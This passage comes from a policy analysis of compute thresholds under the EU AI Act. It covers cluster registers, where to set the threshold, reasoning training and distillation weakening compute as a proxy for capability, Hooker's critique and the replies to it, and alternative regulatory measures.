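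Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners, using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Epoch AI already has a public database of more than 500 clusters, and uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of the largest data centres. A foreign company's location is less of an obstacle here, because satellite images do not require its cooperation. However, Erben and colleagues worry that such monitoring would seem intrusive, and would reserve it for companies under strong suspicion.

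Biden's order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed would take about three days to perform 10^25 operations and about a month to perform 10^26. A cluster a tenth as fast, with around 10,000 H100 chips, could reach the EU threshold in a month without having to be reported. The EU would therefore need a lower reporting limit than the American one.

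A register shows what a company could train, which may be very different from what it did train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, the site would perform 10^25 operations in about 15 hours. Its existence is almost no evidence of how many models above the threshold anyone has trained there. The register is more useful for narrowing the search, because a company without access to a large cluster is unlikely to have trained a frontier model.

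Even this depends on large runs taking place at large sites. If developers can train one model across many smaller clusters, each site will account for only part of the run's compute, and some may be too small for the register. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who spread a run over several locations include network details in their notifications, but this only helps with developers who notify. They also discuss Shavit's 2023 proposal for chips that log their own activity for inspectors to check. This could reveal both understated and undeclared runs, but the technology did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote, and it would need chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and governments around the world to cooperate.

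Employees may know about a false figure or an undeclared model that outside records would not reveal. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at developers and cloud companies, including a way to report anonymously, but leave open whether the directive is sufficient. Many of these employees work in the United States or China, where an EU directive would probably give them little protection.

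## Where to set the threshold, and when compute stops indicating capability

A regulator has to decide what a threshold is for before choosing a number. It might want to catch the newest and most advanced models, so that it learns early about capabilities nobody has seen before. Or it might want to catch every model that has reached a certain level of capability. The first kind of threshold has to rise over time because the largest training runs keep growing. The second has to fall because better methods let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute.

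### Why the 2025 report recommends 10^26

Erben and colleagues choose the first aim, and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To follow a fixed level of capability, a regulator would have to know how fast training methods are improving, and measuring that at the scale of frontier models is too expensive. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would also bring in old models that had used a lot of compute, unless the law added a cut-off date. Erben and colleagues also expect some capabilities to become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance because other AI models help defend against them. The AI Act's wording supports their choice, since it defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

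They therefore recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they say 10^25 could be reasonable, depending on the regulator's goals. Their recommendation is based more on how many models the authorities can examine than on evidence about the risk at either level.

At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months (ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years). Had the Commission adopted 10^26 when the report came out in October 2025, the new threshold would have been as outdated by April 2027 as the old one was on the day of the change. A threshold of 10^26 also meets the authors' target for the number of models covered only briefly. Public data showed three models above it in September 2025, which is too few, and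 Epoch's median projection for the start of 2027 was about 30, which is too many.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute, could avoid repeated decisions about where to set it. The largest run on record is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues worry that developers could not plan around such a threshold, and that leading laboratories might disclose their figures strategically to move it. Errors in outsiders' estimates of the largest run would also make the threshold inaccurate. Erben and colleagues mention a more robust version that follows the growth trend across frontier models instead of a single run.

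The report's summary suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year. Frontier compute doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next one. The authors also recommend that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a rule change doesn't surprise developers halfway through a training run. However, companies can schedule their work around fixed review dates, and a breakthrough may come just after a review.

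In the main text, however, the authors lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Its staff would build up knowledge of training methods and could respond to a breakthrough at once, but companies would face more uncertainty. A minimum period between changes would reduce this.

The EU's experience so far seems to support updating the threshold by formula rather than reviewing it more often. The Commission can already change the threshold but appears not to have done so, and more frequent reviews help little when an authority is reluctant to decide.

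### The case for a lower threshold

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Sevilla estimated. Another developer could reach the same capability with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, and with about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The 10^25 threshold would cover both later models, but a threshold of 10^26 would miss them. Their developers may also have less money and experience for safety work than the first developer had.

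Erben and colleagues would have the Commission use its power to designate such models individually, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. This approach relies heavily on designation. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from 20 of the 23 models that Epoch's table placed at or above 10^25 FLOP in September 2025.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing models above the threshold and raising it if the tests reveal nothing dangerous. Erben and colleagues also want evaluation results to guide changes. By that standard, their recommendation to raise the threshold came early, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August 2026 and so could not yet require the evaluations that would justify raising it.

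The argument from limited staff is also weaker if the authorities don't need to examine every model they hear about. A regulator could require notification above a low threshold and detailed evaluation above a higher one. The AI Act attaches both requirements to the same classification, so separating them would probably require changing the law.

### What a compute total leaves out

Any threshold of this kind relies on compute to rank models roughly by capability. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published an article on why compute was becoming less reliable for this. Sevilla and Erben gave feedback on the article but did not write it. Its figures describe the models of that time.

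Their main example was reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for successful attempts at problems. They compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. They estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, and thought that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

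OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm this, and o1 also uses more compute for each answer, so training explains only part of the improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is firmer evidence. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with the reinforcement learning included, the total is less than half the EU threshold.

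Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

How developers now divide their compute is less clear, because no leading developer appears to have published a breakdown for its 2026 models. The joint article reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. At that pace, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in about four to seven months. After that, it could not grow much faster than the developer's total compute.

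A growing share of reasoning training could make total compute a worse guide to capability, as the writers feared, or a better one. A compute threshold works worst when reasoning training uses little compute, because the training then adds a lot of capability but almost nothing to the total. Once developers use as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, the total doubles and the model is more likely to cross the threshold. Models with very different mixtures of the two would still be hard to compare.

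Some techniques improve a model without adding much to its official compute total. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. The official total also omits the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, yet OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

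Distillation is a smaller problem if the same company made both models and has already notified the Commission of the larger one, because the Commission then has some idea of what the smaller one can do. But the Commission may not know about a company that distils a competitor's model.

Tools add capability after training has ended. The writers showed that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without them, and pointed to Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's models work with external tools and databases. Even a complete count of training compute could not capture this. They still thought new capabilities would probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute, so regulators could use a threshold to decide where to look.

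### Hooker's objections and the replies

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had already made a broader case against the policy. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold. Sevilla was one of many people who commented on drafts, and Erben and colleagues later answered the essay point by point.

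Hooker's first evidence was that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models under 13 billion parameters doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. But these comparisons count parameters rather than training operations. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much training compute, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Both models were also well below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models lead the field.

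Erben and colleagues accept that small models will catch up, and reply that the Commission can designate them. Designation works for a model whose abilities are already publicly known, but it gives up the early warning that was one of the main reasons to use compute.

Hooker also objected that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. The authors answer that a threshold for the leading models has a clear purpose. That is a good reason for a threshold that moves with the frontier, but it doesn't determine what the number should be. They leave the exact count of models to a future market analysis, so Hooker's objection applies to 10^26 as well.

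Their reply on measurement is stronger. Hooker pointed out that the laws did not specify how to count compute for mixtures of experts or models that use lower-precision numbers, which left loopholes. The two formulas and the Commission's guidelines have since settled most of these cases, though not always as the authors wanted.

The replies are weakest on what happens outside training. Hooker cited estimates that techniques applied after training, such as letting a model reason step by step or choose the best of several answers, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and colleagues put these techniques outside the scope of the threshold because they expect other companies to apply them downstream, but OpenAI itself sells models that reason at length. Erben and colleagues also argue that small but capable models give no reason to lower the threshold,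 yet later write that better data should lead to adjusting it.

The two sides largely agree that fixed thresholds go out of date. Hooker proposed a threshold that automatically selects the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. Erben and colleagues also want a moving threshold but would keep compute as the main measure.

### Cheap gains on an unchanged base

Erben and colleagues name two developments that could undermine their approach. One is that developers stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then advance while total compute stayed nearly the same, and no choice of threshold would help. A much lower threshold would cover a great many models without reliably identifying the leading ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, and cited the continued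 growth of training compute. That growth shows that developers were still using more compute, but not that the additional compute made their models better.

OpenAI has since released the pre-training loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss is a model's prediction error before post-training, which OpenAI reported as log-perplexity on a sample of its own code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come from post-training and reasoning (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

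GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Epoch AI's capabilities index, which gives o3 a similar score of 147, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 22-point gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

Half of the feared development seems to have already happened at OpenAI while the authors were writing. The data don't show whether the gains were also cheap, which is the other half, because loss doesn't measure the cost of post-training. The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period and the sample of code was small. The pattern did not last, and OpenAI's base models have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

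### Efficiency that outruns compute

The other danger is that algorithmic efficiency could grow faster than compute. Ho, Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency in language models was growing between 1.8- and 5.3-fold a year. Sevilla's figure of threefold is near the middle of that range. Most of the range is below the 4.5-fold annual growth of compute, but the top is above it.

Patel and Han (2026) produced a newer estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, close to the bottom of the range. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold.

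The OpenAI data suggest that something sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. This does not mean that efficiency grew seven times as fast. A typical scaling law has the form

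L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are positive constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the last term shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. A faster fall therefore points to better methods, a jump in compute, or both, and the losses alone cannot separate them.

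A one-off catch-up could also explain much of the change. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case, the slow period was as unusual as the fast one. The capability indices do not show the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The data cover only one company and less than a year of faster progress, so it is too early to conclude that efficiency has overtaken compute.

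The comparison of growth rates may also matter less than the authors suggest. If every developer adopts the same better methods, the largest runs still produce the best models, however fast the methods improve. A threshold for the leading models fails when one developer has a method that the others lack.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives a recent example of such a gap. Magic, which has far fewer chips than the largest laboratories, describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. It used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3. With ten times as much compute, about a sixth of the EU threshold, Magic's model predicted text better than any openly available base model. The best closed models are further ahead, so this is not yet a frontier model below the threshold, but it shows how one could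 arise.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A limit on training cost would work much like a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues consider it feasible but see little advantage in it. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed sum would buy about 35% more operations each year, so the compute allowed under the limit would rise on its own, but far more slowly than frontier compute.

Benchmark scores measure capability directly, including the effects of distillation and reasoning training. But they also depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and a low score may only mean that the tester failed to bring out an ability the model has. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score and using it alongside compute. As Transformer points out, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be a heavy burden on start-ups, so a regulator would still need a simple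 first filter to decide which models to test.

Pachocki proposes pre-training loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike compute, it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Developers under a limit on pre-training loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Regulators would also need a common test, because losses measured on different text, or with different ways of dividing it into tokens, are not comparable.

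The Epoch and Google DeepMind writers also suggest regulating applications or whole companies. Rules for applications can account for a model's tools and the setting in which people use it, but they come late if the danger lies in the model itself, especially once anyone can download it. Rules for companies avoid having to decide which operations belong to which model, and would not need rewriting each time training methods change. California's revenue test is a step in this direction, but a revenue test alone would miss a well-funded start-up with few sales. A company rule might instead be based on the total compute a developer uses in a year, which regulators could estimate from its chips.
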